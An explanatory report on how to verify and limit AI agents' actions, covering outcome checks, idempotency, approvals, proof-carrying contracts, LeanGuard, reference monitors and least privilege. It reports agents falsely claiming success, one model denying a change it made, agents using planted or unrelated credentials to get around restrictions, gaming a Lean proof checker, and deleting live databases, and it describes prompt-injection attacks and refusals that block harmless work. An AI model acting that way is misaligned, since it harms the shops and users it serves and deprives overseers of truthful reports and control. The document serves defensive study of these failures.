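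Matching totals are weaker evidence than matching entries, because a missing 80-euro refund and a duplicate 80-euro refund cancel out in the total. Schrock therefore requires a match on the identifier, the account and every other detail that could change the consequence. If the other system's answer is missing, outdated or contradictory, the outcome stays indeterminate.

Reconciliation fails when the ledgers are not separate. If the shop's software copies the payment company's messages into its ledger, an error in those messages appears in both ledgers. Two accurate ledgers can also disagree for a few days because they record a payment at different stages. Neither ledger covers other kinds of effects, such as the addition of a customer's address to a block list.

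### Measuring physical effects

When an agent controls a robot or a laboratory instrument, someone has to measure the physical result. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated robot, and used the simulator's data as the true state of the world. Every model that failed any trials mistook at least some of those failures for successes, and DeepSeek V3.1 mistook all of its failures for successes.

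In a real warehouse, testers must rely on sensors because there is no simulator to check. A scale can show that a box contains something the weight of a lamp, but not that the object is a working lamp or that a robot rather than a worker put it there. If the scale is stuck, it will give the same reading for an empty box. A camera is a better second check than another scale of the same model, because it is less likely to fail in the same way. As Zhu and Cai point out, physical consequences cannot always be reset, so a tester may not be able to repeat the action to check a doubtful measurement.

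### When a request times out

When a refund request times out, an agent can check the payment company's records and resend the request only if the refund isn't there. This can duplicate the refund if the original request is still on its way. In Li's experiments with simulated services, the strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of episodes in which the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, because the lookup found nothing and they sent the request again.

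More careful checking cannot fix this. Suppose an agent always completes the task within a time *T* when the original request has failed for good. To do so, it must resend the request within that time. Now suppose that the original is merely slow and takes effect after a delay δ, and that effects take a further time λ to appear in a lookup. If

δ > *T* + λ,

everything the agent can see before resending is the same in both cases. It therefore resends in both, and in the second case the action happens twice.

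Waiting before the lookup works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In the simulation, when requests arrived 90 seconds late, waiting two minutes gave exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave exactly one effect in only 84%.

An idempotency key is a label that keeps a repeated request from acting twice, so an agent can retry without knowing whether its earlier request took effect. If the agent uses the same key for the original request and every retry, and resends until the service replies, the request takes effect exactly once, because the reply guarantees at least one effect and the key prevents a second. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late-arriving requests that agents resent with the original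 key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off their first attempt or changed it when they retried, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the end.

A lookup that misses recent effects can be worse than no lookup. Agents duplicated 28% to 31% of the actions they could look up, compared with 13% of similar actions they had no way to look up. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, but with one they trusted the result.

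If the shop's owner cancels a refund while its outcome is unknown, a retry with the same key will pay the customer at most once, but possibly after the cancellation. Li, Xu and colleagues have the system look up the key before retrying. If the effect exists, the system returns the original receipt. If the service confirms that it does not, the system checks the permissions again before resending. If the service can't confirm either, the request stays pending. Schrock is stricter and requires any attempt after a confirmed failure to start again as a new action. Both approaches are safer than a plain retry when permissions can change, but they may leave a customer waiting.

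### False reports of success

Many shops would rely on the agent's own closing message to learn whether a refund went through. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a false report of success as one where

φ_exec < φ_report.

Here φ_exec is 1 if the record of the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and φ_report is 1 if the agent states or strongly implies in its final report that it did. Each is 0 otherwise.

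*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and about 48% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. The difference may be because the simulated telecom customers could check the result themselves, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Older coding agents that explicitly reported success or failure falsely claimed success in 76% of their failures.

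These percentages are shares of failed runs. The 616 false claims amount to about 6% of all the customer-service conversations. If every successful run also ended with the agent claiming success, about 7% of claims of success were false. A closing message is therefore some evidence that a refund went through, but a shop that relied on it for thousands of refunds would miss many failures.

Asking another language model to read the conversation helped little. The best of five judge models, all now superseded, scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept confident wording whether or not the agent had done the work. A simple program trained on word patterns scored about 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks, but when it flagged a tenth of the conversations, half the flags were false alarms. Checking the database is more reliable than either method.

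Agents can also deny making changes that they made. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B said it had refused to make the change but made it anyway. Khurdi had expected this to be common, but only one of the 16 damaging runs by two other models on that task included such a refusal. In Kaya and colleagues' database trials, agents that had caused damage left no usable account of it at least 20% of the time, mostly because they ran out of turns before writing a report.

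A false report does not establish that an agent was lying. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that some agents in simulated physical environments reported success before making any progress. The researchers could not tell from behavior alone whether these agents had misjudged the situation or had used the report as a default way to end the task.

### What an outcome reveals about reasons

An agent can issue a correct refund through bad reasoning, for example by obeying an instruction planted in an email that also contains a true complaint. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses "corrupt success" for tasks that agents complete by breaking rules, such as by skipping a required check. According to Advani, that study found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that a benchmark had counted as successes.

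A good outcome can also be luck. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in five of its 32 runs of Khurdi's approval task, so a tester who watched only one run would have had an 84% chance of seeing no damage.

Harm is similarly poor evidence of intent. Kaya and colleagues describe three cases in which agents deleted companies' live databases:

- In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent then said that recovery was impossible, but Replit's own tools restored the data.
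- In February 2026, an agent working for DataTalks.Club ran a command to remove infrastructure, using an outdated file that described what existed. It deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon recovered the data from an internal copy.
- In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS had trouble with a login during a test task, found a more powerful credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The hosting company restored the data from its own backups.

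The missing data looks the same whether an agent meant to destroy it, misunderstood an instruction or used an outdated file. The Replit agent's false statement does not establish which of these happened either. The successful recovery shows that the statement was wrong, but not that the agent knew it was wrong.

The database trials include clear examples of harm with an ordinary explanation. On the database system Valkey, 23 of the 57 trials with permanent losses involved a command meant to empty the test data. The agents ran it without first switching databases, and every new connection started in the database that held the live data.

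In other trials, the agents' behavior looked more deliberate. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent found and used an administrator's credential that the researchers had planted, mostly after the database had refused a request. The sequence of requests is good evidence that these agents got around a restriction. But most used the credential to make a change that their own account did not permit, so trying to finish the assigned task is enough to explain what they did.

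## What can be established before a request runs?

A bank statement can show that the refund agent paid the wrong amount, but only after the money has gone. Checks made beforehand can stop a bad payment, and they differ considerably in what they prove.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the configuration | What the agent could do | What it will do |
| A trial run on a copy | What the request did to the copy | Whether the live system will react in the same way |
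| A rule check on the exact request | That the request obeys the written rules | Whether the rules prevent harm |
| A person's approval | That someone accepted this request | Whether that person read and understood it |
| A machine-checked proof | That no outcome in a model of the tool breaks an agreed limit | Whether the model and the limit are right |

A person's approval is hard to rank in this order. It provides weaker evidence about consequences than a good rule check does, but it is the only entry that provides direct evidence of what somebody wanted.

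### Reading the configuration

Before an agent starts, an operator can list its tools, its credentials and the settings that make it stop and ask. For the refund agent, the list would show whether it could refund any order or only those with an open complaint, and whether anything caps the amount. It would not show how the agent will use those permissions.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agent permissions, uses Replit's deleted database as its example. The agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, but nothing else enforced the freeze, and a single credential gave access to both the development database and the live one. Anyone who had checked that credential beforehand could have seen that the agent could delete live records, whatever its instructions were.

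An operator can also check settings that don't apply to the program being run. Many coding harnesses have a file that lists which tool calls to allow, refuse or ask about. According to UT Austin, those settings do not cover a program that calls an outside service directly, such as a nightly job that sends marks to a university's grading system. Nobody is there overnight to answer a prompt either, so an approval step exists only if the developer has written one.

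### Trying the request on a copy

A trial run can reveal consequences that are hard to see in the text of a request. The shop could copy its order database, connect the copy to a simulated payment service and run the refund there. If the agent had left out the amount, the copy would show a refund of 200 euros instead of 80.

The result applies to the live system only as far as the copy resembles it. A simulated payment service that rejected requests without an amount would hide the omission, and no copy can show how the customer's bank will respond. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents caused the Valkey losses by emptying the wrong database, a mistake that a copy with only one database would not have exposed.

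The operator also has to send the same request that it tested in the trial. If it runs the agent again on the live system, the model may write a different request that the trial did not test.

### Checking the request against rules

In a rule check, a gateway compares the request and some facts about the current state with written rules. Work from UT Austin separates several grounds for refusal that developers tend to treat as one. A refund request might lack an order number. Even a well-formed request might name an order that does not exist, ask for something this agent may not do, or need an approval that nobody has given.

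*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes one company's gateway, which puts each request into canonical form, then allows it, refuses it or defers it to a person. If the gateway cannot decide, for instance because a policy is missing, the request does not run. In the company's own tests on a single workstation, a decision typically took about 2 milliseconds, so speed is no obstacle. The gateway is not designed to determine whether anyone intended the request.

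Rules can miss cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee. If the shop lets its agent refund up to 100 euros without approval, an 80-euro refund passes whether it was prompted by a broken lamp or by an instruction hidden in an email.

### Approving one exact request

If the shop's owner approves only the goal "sort out the broken lamp", the agent later chooses which order to refund, how much and when, without the owner having approved those details. UT Austin recommends that the software prepare the complete request without sending it, then show a person its targets, values, timing and the conditions it relies on. For the lamp, the request would be to refund 80 euros on order 81, provided that the shop has refunded nothing on that order so far.

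The approval then records a fingerprint of the request, the approver's identity, an expiry time (15 minutes in the lecture's example) and a single-use random number. The fingerprint should cover the command that will actually run, including any arguments the harness adds.

### When something changes after the check

A check can be correct when someone makes it and wrong by the time the request runs. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

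| Change after the check | What could go wrong | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| The amount goes from 80 to 200 euros | The shop pays 200 on an approval for 80 | The fingerprint no longer matches |
| A colleague refunds the lamp by hand | The customer receives the money twice | The system looks again at what the shop has already refunded |
| The shop lowers the agent's limit to 50 euros | The gateway applies the old limit | The decision records which version of the rules it used |
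| The agent sends the approved request again | The shop pays twice on one approval | The approval works only once |

The colleague's refund is the easiest of these to miss because the agent's request stays identical. An approval that covered only the arguments would still look valid. UT Austin therefore advises checking the conditions again just before the request runs. If any has changed, the system should stop and prepare a new request for approval rather than adapt the old one. Fatmi's gateway ties each decision to fingerprints of the request and the state and to the version of the rules, and the tool does not run if any of these differs.

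Even a late recheck leaves a short gap in which the colleague could act. The safeguard Wix describes narrows the gap further, because the server that handles the refund also does the check.

An approval can also depend on too much. If its fingerprint covered the whole order database, any purchase by another customer would cancel the approval. Developers have to identify the facts that the decision depends on, and a fact they overlook can change without anyone noticing.

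### Allowed and wanted

Even when these safeguards show that a request obeys the rules, they cannot show that it is what the user wanted. Bhatia and Neuman recommend that systems report the two separately, with a pass or fail on the rules and an openly uncertain estimate of whether the action matches the user's wishes. Verifiable Intent, a payment standard from Mastercard and Google, uses cryptography to tie the amount, the merchant and the time window to a person's authorization. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, with no claim that it enforces them. Bhatia and Neuman consider the engineering sound but criticize the name, which they worry will lead auditors and users to think the standard establishes more than it does.

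Turning an estimate into a decision to act or stop still requires a threshold. Developers can't calibrate that threshold properly because user feedback measures what people tolerate, which may differ from what they asked for. Bhatia and Neuman would set it mainly by how hard the action is to reverse. Reporting the two results separately is good advice, but a figure such as "85% likely to match your wishes" is still falsely precise if nobody can ever check it.

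An approval of the exact request is better evidence of what the user wanted, but it covers only what the screen showed. An owner who approves an 80-euro refund for a broken lamp might well refuse it after learning that the lamp was fine.

### Proof-carrying code

The author of a rule has to foresee every situation in which a permitted request could do harm. A proof can instead deal with the consequences of one particular action. The method comes from work in the 1990s on a different problem, which was how a computer could safely run a program written by a stranger. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, sets out the following procedure:

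1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of the computer's memory a program may read.
2. A fixed procedure turns the program and the policy into a logical statement, called the verification condition. If the statement is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The program's author proves the statement and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The recipient works out the statement independently and checks that the proof establishes it.
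5. If it does, the program runs with no further safety checks.

The recipient has to trust the policy and a small checking program, but not the code's author. If someone tampers with the code or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the code that arrives is still safe.

A proof can be very hard to find but is quick to check. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed. They found that producing the proofs was the main practical difficulty.

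### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this division of labor to an agent's requests. A program called the Airlock sits between the agent and its tools, and the agent must send a proof with every request.

1. **Contract.** The parties state, in a formal language, the limits that must hold at every moment, the tools the agent may use and what it may see. A contract can also include a goal that triggers payment and a deadline.
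2. **Tool models.** Each tool comes with a description of every state the system might pass through while the tool runs. This includes failures, partial results and changes that other people make in the meantime.
3. **Obligation.** For each request, the Airlock writes down the statement that the agent must prove.
4. **Proof.** The agent, or a separate program working for it, writes a proof in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check.
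5. **Checker.** If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the request. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message and can try again.

Let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call with arguments *i* that starts in state *s* might pass through state *s*′. Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* respects the contract. Ignoring delays, the obligation is that, for every active state *s* that respects the contract and fits what the agent can see,

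∃*s*′ *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′)  and  ∀*s*′ [*D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ *C*(*s*′)].

The ∀ part requires every possible state during the call to respect the contract, and the ∃ part requires the model to cover the call. Without the ∃ part, a call missing from the model would have no modeled outcomes, so the ∀ part would be trivially true.

The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved, because a valid proof of some other statement would be useless. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited a Lean submission system by redefining its notation so that the statement they had to prove became trivial.

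The state may change while the agent writes a proof. An approval of the kind UT Austin describes lapses when a condition changes, but here the agent can prove in advance that certain changes do not matter. While the Airlock waits, it repeatedly runs its own short routine, called a control step, which keeps the contract within its limits or closes it. The agent chooses a number *n*, and its proof must hold in every state reachable within *n* control steps. The proof expires if more than *n* steps run or if another of the agent's requests runs first.

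### A hotel accepted and a hotel refused

The paper's main example is a contract in which a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agency's agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, fees included. It may send the passport only to the consulate, and it may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A language model produces the ratings, and both sides fixed the model and its prompt when they signed.

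The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The price is within the budget, but the hotel has no recorded rating. Any state with this booking would break the rating clause, so the obligation is false and no valid proof exists. The Airlock refuses the request. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded 5.

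Next the agent gets a rating of 8 for the Hotel Aurora and asks to book it for one night at 900 euros. In simplified form, the booking tool's model allows two results. Either the booking fails and commitments stay at 0, or it succeeds and they rise to 900. Both totals are below 2,000, the rating is high enough and the passport has not been sent anywhere. The agent can prove this, so the booking goes ahead.

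The Airlock did not detect the commission. It refused the cheap hotel because the rating was missing, and would have done the same if the agent had just been careless.

A simpler gateway could protect the 2,000-euro budget by capping each night at 600 euros, since three nights would then cost at most 1,800. But it would reject a plan of 900, 500 and 500 euros, even though that totals only 1,900. With proofs, the agent only has to show for each request that the money already committed plus the new amount is at most 2,000.

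The budget counts commitments rather than charges, because charges can arrive late. If the Airlock waited for receipts, the agent could make three bookings of 900 euros before the first receipt came in and owe 2,700. The paper's payment tool therefore records the maximum amount before it asks the payment provider to issue the instruction. If the provider never charges more than that maximum,

total charged ≤ total recorded ≤ 2,000.

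### The theorem and what it assumes

The paper's main theorem applies to every agent, including a hostile one, and to any sequence of requests and proofs. If its seven assumptions are true, the protection the parties specified holds in the real world at every moment from the contract's start to its close.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
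| The tool models cover everything the tools can do | The booking tool also sends the hotel a copy of the passport, and its model leaves this out |
| The control step starts the contract within its limits and keeps it there between requests | The Airlock starts the contract when the deadline has already passed |
| The Airlock runs as designed, with no gaps between its operations | It books a room for 950 euros on a proof for 900 |
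| The recorded state remains a true description of the world | A hotel charges more than the recorded maximum |
| Limits on the record are enough to protect the parties in the world | The record counts hotel bookings but leaves out the visa fee |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own password for the booking site |

The theorem adds three guarantees for contracts in a standard form, which only the payment routine or the control step can close. Payment to the agency starts only if the trip and visa are in place at that moment, the contract ends early only for a stated reason, and closing begins by the deadline.

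None of the assumptions is about the agent's reasoning or honesty. Engineers can check the tool models and records without an agent present, and because the agent is isolated, the result holds for any agent the parties choose. This is an advantage over evidence from reasoning traces, which researchers have to collect again for each new model.

The theorem does not guarantee that the agent will book the family's trip, since an agent that never finds a valid proof stays within its limits but books nothing. Ciliberto and colleagues have checked their mathematics in Lean, but they have not tested how often agents find the proofs they need, how long that takes or what it costs. The travel session is an illustration, and its proofs are schematic.

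### LeanGuard, where the agent proves nothing

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Lean differently and reports test results for it. The agent sends ordinary requests. The host software, which runs the tools, looks up the relevant facts in the live database and applies rules written in Lean. A request passes only if some rule permits it, no rule forbids it, it meets every requirement that applies and no check produces an error. Rules can refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to have read an order before changing it.

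In the paper's example, an attacker plants an instruction for a shop's agent to charge a price difference to the attacker's gift card, along with a claim that the customer has agreed. The host ignores the claim because it never counts text returned by a tool as evidence. It rejects the charge because it finds no confirmation from the customer and no such card on the account. A genuine confirmation covers one exact action in one state and can be used only once.

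LeanGuard uses Lean to prove, when developers build the policy, that its rule checker always gives the answer that the rules' formal meaning requires. Under a Proof-Carrying Contract, an agent must prove something about the consequences of a particular request, but LeanGuard requires no such proof. It will therefore allow something harmful if a rule permits it.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 278 simulated customer-service tasks. They also ran attacks from DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection. Direct attacks reach the agent as a user's message, and indirect ones arrive in data it reads. In the guarded runs below, an agent whose request was refused received the rule it had broken and a hint.

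| Measure | Unguarded | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran and changed something, customer-service tasks | At least 33 | 0 |
| Customer-service tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless DTap tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero follows from the design, since the system runs only calls its rules allow. The small drop in completed customer-service tasks could easily be due to chance, although the rate for retail tasks alone fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. When LeanGuard refused without giving a reason, overall completion fell to 68.9%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

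The DTap figures overstate the benefit. The agent in those tests had permission to read data but not to change it, which blocked harmless tasks as well as many attacks. In the travel and finance tests, the success rates of direct attacks and harmless tasks both fell to 0%. The telecom tests are more informative because their harmless tasks rarely require changes. In those tests, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while completion of harmless tasks stayed at about 75%.

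LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a false statement about a bill. A check on requests cannot prevent this kind of harm unless the agent's reply also has to pass through it.

A separate program searched for small changes that would make refused requests acceptable, and proved that the rules allowed the changed requests. It succeeded for 88 of 252 refusals caused by wrong argument values, though the researchers ran it only after the tasks had ended. In 18 cases, it changed the payment method for a flight change from a travel certificate to a card. The proof shows that the airline's rules allow this, but the customer may have wanted to use the certificate.

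### Writing the rules and the models

For the customer-service tests, Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules, written in 583 lines of Lean. An AI tool drafted the rules and people corrected them. The DTap tests required reviewed descriptions of 199 tools. This would be a lot of work for a small shop, though a modest amount for a bank.

The Lean rules also left out some of the policies' requirements. A language-model judge compared the agents' calls with the original plain-English policies and flagged 6.5% of the guarded episodes, against 9.7% of the unguarded ones. Some flags were the judge's mistakes, and others concerned requirements missing from the Lean rules, such as when to hand a customer over to a person.

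Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example. A contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. Every request could then come with a valid proof even though the trip would be useless. They suggest that AI assistants could look for such cases before the parties sign, but have not tried this. If a contract depends on a model's ratings, a hotel could also write its description to get a higher rating.

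A mistake in a tool model is harder to notice than a missing rule. Suppose the shop's contract forbids the agent from ever blocking a customer, but the model of the refund tool omits the fact that Stripe blocks the customer when the refund reason is "fraudulent". The agent can then supply a valid proof that a refund with that reason blocks nobody, even though it will block the customer.

### Refusing legitimate requests

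Developers can protect against incomplete models by blocking any action the models don't describe, but this makes the agent less useful to users. In the DTap tests, LeanGuard blocked 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effects. Almost half were general shell commands, which can do nearly anything.

Sankar and colleagues also traced 1,918 harmless tasks that agents completed without LeanGuard and failed with it. In 992 of them, the first obstacle was a refusal to register a patient in the medical tests. In another 810, the agent lacked permission or approval for a change it needed to make. A single badly chosen restriction can therefore account for about half of the failures, and it would be easy to fix once someone had counted the refusals.

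A refusal can also come at a bad moment, as in Bhatia and Neuman's example of the flat, where the deposit was forfeited. A person faced with the agency's excessive demand could have negotiated, or decided that the deposit was worth the loss of privacy. The monitor stopped the process without offering that choice. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching a remedy, such as a cancellation, to the permission, so that a system that stops halfway can undo what it has done. But they worry that easy remedies might tempt developers to weaken the original checks.

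### Approving without reading

Sending every doubtful request to a person makes the check depend on that person's attention. If the shop's agent makes 10,000 refund requests a month and each takes 30 seconds to review, the reviews take about 83 hours a month. Bhatia and Neuman point to research on security warnings, which people often ignore after seeing too many. If the threshold for review is set very cautiously to prevent the agent's errors, people can get used to approving everything. The record would then contain a genuine approval of the exact request, even though the person who approved it never read it.

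UT Austin would save people's attention for the requests that matter most. An agent could read files and make local, reversible edits without asking. Creating a shared draft would require only a notification. A person would have to approve the exact action before the agent sent an email or published a grade, and deleting data would normally require approval from two people. If nobody were available to approve a request, it would wait.

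The LeanGuard tests don't show how well people do this job, because a language model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen. The model made mistakes, including an approval that ignored the user's payment limit. An operator could test its own staff by occasionally inserting refund requests they should refuse, such as one for an order with no complaint, and counting how many they approve.

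## What does control over authority guarantee when the reasoning is unknown?

An operator who cannot count on people to read every request can still limit what the agent is able to bring about. The case for doing so rests on an argument in which the agent's reasoning never appears:

1. A condition holds when the agent starts, for example that it has refunded no more than 1,000 euros today.
2. Every route by which the agent could break the condition passes through a check.
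3. The agent cannot alter the check or the records it uses.
4. The check admits a request only if the condition will still hold afterwards, whichever way the request turns out.
5. So the condition holds for as long as the agent runs, whatever its reasons for acting.

The proof proceeds one request at a time. The condition is true before the first request. An admitted request keeps it true, a refused request changes nothing, and the agent has no other way to act. An agent obeying a planted instruction therefore stays within the limit, as an honest agent does. The theorem behind Proof-Carrying Contracts has the same form, and its fourth step is a proof for each request.

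The argument covers only what the agent does. If a colleague refunds 300 euros by hand, the shop's total may pass 1,000 euros even though the agent's own refunds stayed below that limit. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The shop could apply its limit to the agent's refunds alone, or leave room within the limit for refunds it cannot stop.

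### The reference monitor

The argument is older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force on computers that held both secret and unclassified information. The worrying attacker was a user with legitimate access, so keeping strangers out was not enough. The report proposed a reference monitor, which works without judging users' intentions. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

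Anderson set three requirements for such a mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. The first requirement matches step 3 of the argument, and the second matches step 2. The third concerns how to know that the mechanism works as intended.

A Honeywell system of the time failed all three. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that protection suspended. The operating system could be counted as the monitor instead, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify, and several teams had broken into it.

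Anderson considered break-in exercises weak proof of security. If a team fails to get in, the system may still have flaws that the team missed. Tests of an agent's behavior have the same weakness, so it is attractive to argue from the agent's surroundings instead.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the second requirement complete mediation, in which the system checks every access to every object for authority. They applied this to startup, recovery and maintenance, which designers tend to forget. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier decision, because the permission may have changed since.

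For the refund agent, step 2 requires a list of everything that can move the shop's money. A check on the refund tool guarantees little if the agent also has a password for the payment company's website. Limiting the agent to a list of approved websites is not enough either, because, as SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point* points out, permission to contact a service can amount to permission to use every function it offers.

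Step 4 depends on knowing what a request will do. A gateway that caps only the stated amount would not limit a refund request that omits the amount, so it must account for Stripe's default or require an amount.

The monitor's guarantee depends on some conditions outside its control. Anderson assumed that the system had correctly identified its users, that the hardware worked, and that buildings and communication lines were secure.

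### Giving the agent less to misuse

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from accidents and attacks, and leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

Suppose the shop has 40 open complaints about items worth 60 euros on average. If the agent can refund only those items, once each, it can cost the shop at most 2,400 euros at that moment. If it can refund any order, the total value of recent sales is at risk. The shop can work out both figures without knowing how likely the agent is to misbehave.

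Least privilege is harder to apply when a program acts for several parties. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated users' code, kept statistics in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

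The compiler had authority from both its owner and its user, and no way to specify which one it was using to open a given file. A list of forbidden file names would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that identifies a file and permits its use. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

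The refund agent is in a similar position, since it uses the shop's authority while reading text from customers. If the shop's complaint system gives it a capability for order 81 only, nothing in the email can make the agent refund order 82. The capability would not prevent an unjustified refund of 80 euros on order 81.

### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can achieve if it watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Let ok(σ) mean that a run σ obeys the policy. An enforceable policy must meet three conditions:

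- It judges each run separately, without reference to other runs the program might have had.
- Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If ¬ok(τ), then ¬ok(τσ) for every continuation σ.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. If ¬ok(σ), then ¬ok(σ[..*i*]) for some *i*, where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. A monitor can enforce such a policy by blocking the step that would cause it.

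| Rule for the refund agent | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above 100 euros | Yes | The amount shows whether a request breaks the rule |
| No more than 1,000 euros a day in total | Yes, with memory | Today's earlier refunds and the new amount show it |
| Every valid complaint eventually leads to a refund | No | Refusing requests cannot make the agent send one |
| Every valid complaint leads to a refund within 14 days | No | The monitor cannot stop the clock |
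| Replies reveal nothing about a customer's fraud rating | Only by a stricter rule | It depends on what the agent would have written in other runs |

The fourth rule is a safety property because a missed deadline is a definite bad event. Schneider used a similar time limit to show that being a safety property is necessary for enforcement but not sufficient. The monitor must also be able to prevent the bad event, and it cannot stop time from passing by refusing actions.

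The last rule concerns information flow. Suppose the agent looks up a customer's fraud rating and then writes, "Your refund will take ten days." If it tells every customer ten days, the reply reveals nothing about the rating, but if it tells customers with a good rating three days, the reply reveals that this customer's rating is bad. A monitor has only the reply to check, and the reply is the same in both cases. Whether it reveals the rating depends on what the agent would have written had the rating been different, so no test of single runs can express the rule exactly.

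A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks every message in the second. In the shop, this would stop the agent from replying to any customer whose rating it had looked up, even if the reply would have revealed nothing.

Schneider noted that a monitor that refuses everything enforces every safety property, because ruling out more behavior never breaks one. Developers who report no successful attacks against their defense have therefore shown little until they also report how much useful work the agent could still do.

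### A limit on the total needs memory

Suppose an agent is allowed to transfer up to 100 euros at a time. It makes 30 transfers of 90 euros, and a gateway that checks each request separately allows them all. The agent has moved 2,700 euros without breaking the rule. If the operator wanted to limit the total, the gateway was enforcing the wrong condition. Lowering the limit per transfer would not fix this, short of banning transfers, because enough small transfers can add up to any total.

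To limit the total to *L*, the gateway has to store the amount *s* already admitted. It admits a new transfer of *a* only if

*s* + *a* ≤ *L*,

and then replaces *s* with *s* + *a*. With a limit of 1,000 euros, it admits eleven transfers of 90, which come to 990, and refuses the twelfth, which would bring the total to 1,080. The stored total starts at zero and no admitted transfer takes it above *L*, so it stays within the limit however the agent orders or divides its requests.

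The gateway must compare and update the total in a single operation, so that it cannot approve two simultaneous requests against the same remaining money. Like the budget in the travel contract, the total should include transfers whose outcome is still unknown. It must also cover all the agents and the whole period that the operator wants to limit. Ten agents with separate limits of 1,000 euros can move 10,000 in total, and a daily limit of 1,000 permits 30,000 in a 30-day month.

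*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) compared checks with and without memory on 500 financial requests that were each valid on their own. The check without memory approved all 500. The one with memory let the agent carry out two by itself, escalated after three and began refusing after eleven. Fernandez built the workload to bring out this difference, so the result does not show how often real agents produce such sequences.

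Memory can also cause wrongful refusals. An earlier version of Fernandez's protocol counted an agent's activity across all contexts, so frequent harmless requests in one place could block an important request elsewhere. The newer version keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, permission and resource.

A limit on total refunds can be a weak guarantee for a busy shop. If ordinary refunds come to 500,000 euros a month, the monthly limit has to be higher than that, and an agent that issued only bad refunds could use all of it. Limits tied to a single order or complaint are much tighter, because they don't grow with the size of the business.

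### Moving authority out of the agent

An operator can start by keeping passwords and payment keys in the gateway. When the agent asks for a refund, the gateway uses the key if the request passes its checks. SecureWorld's *AI Agents Don't Have to Follow Directions* compares this to companies that make administrators check out a privileged account when they need one, instead of giving them permanent server access.

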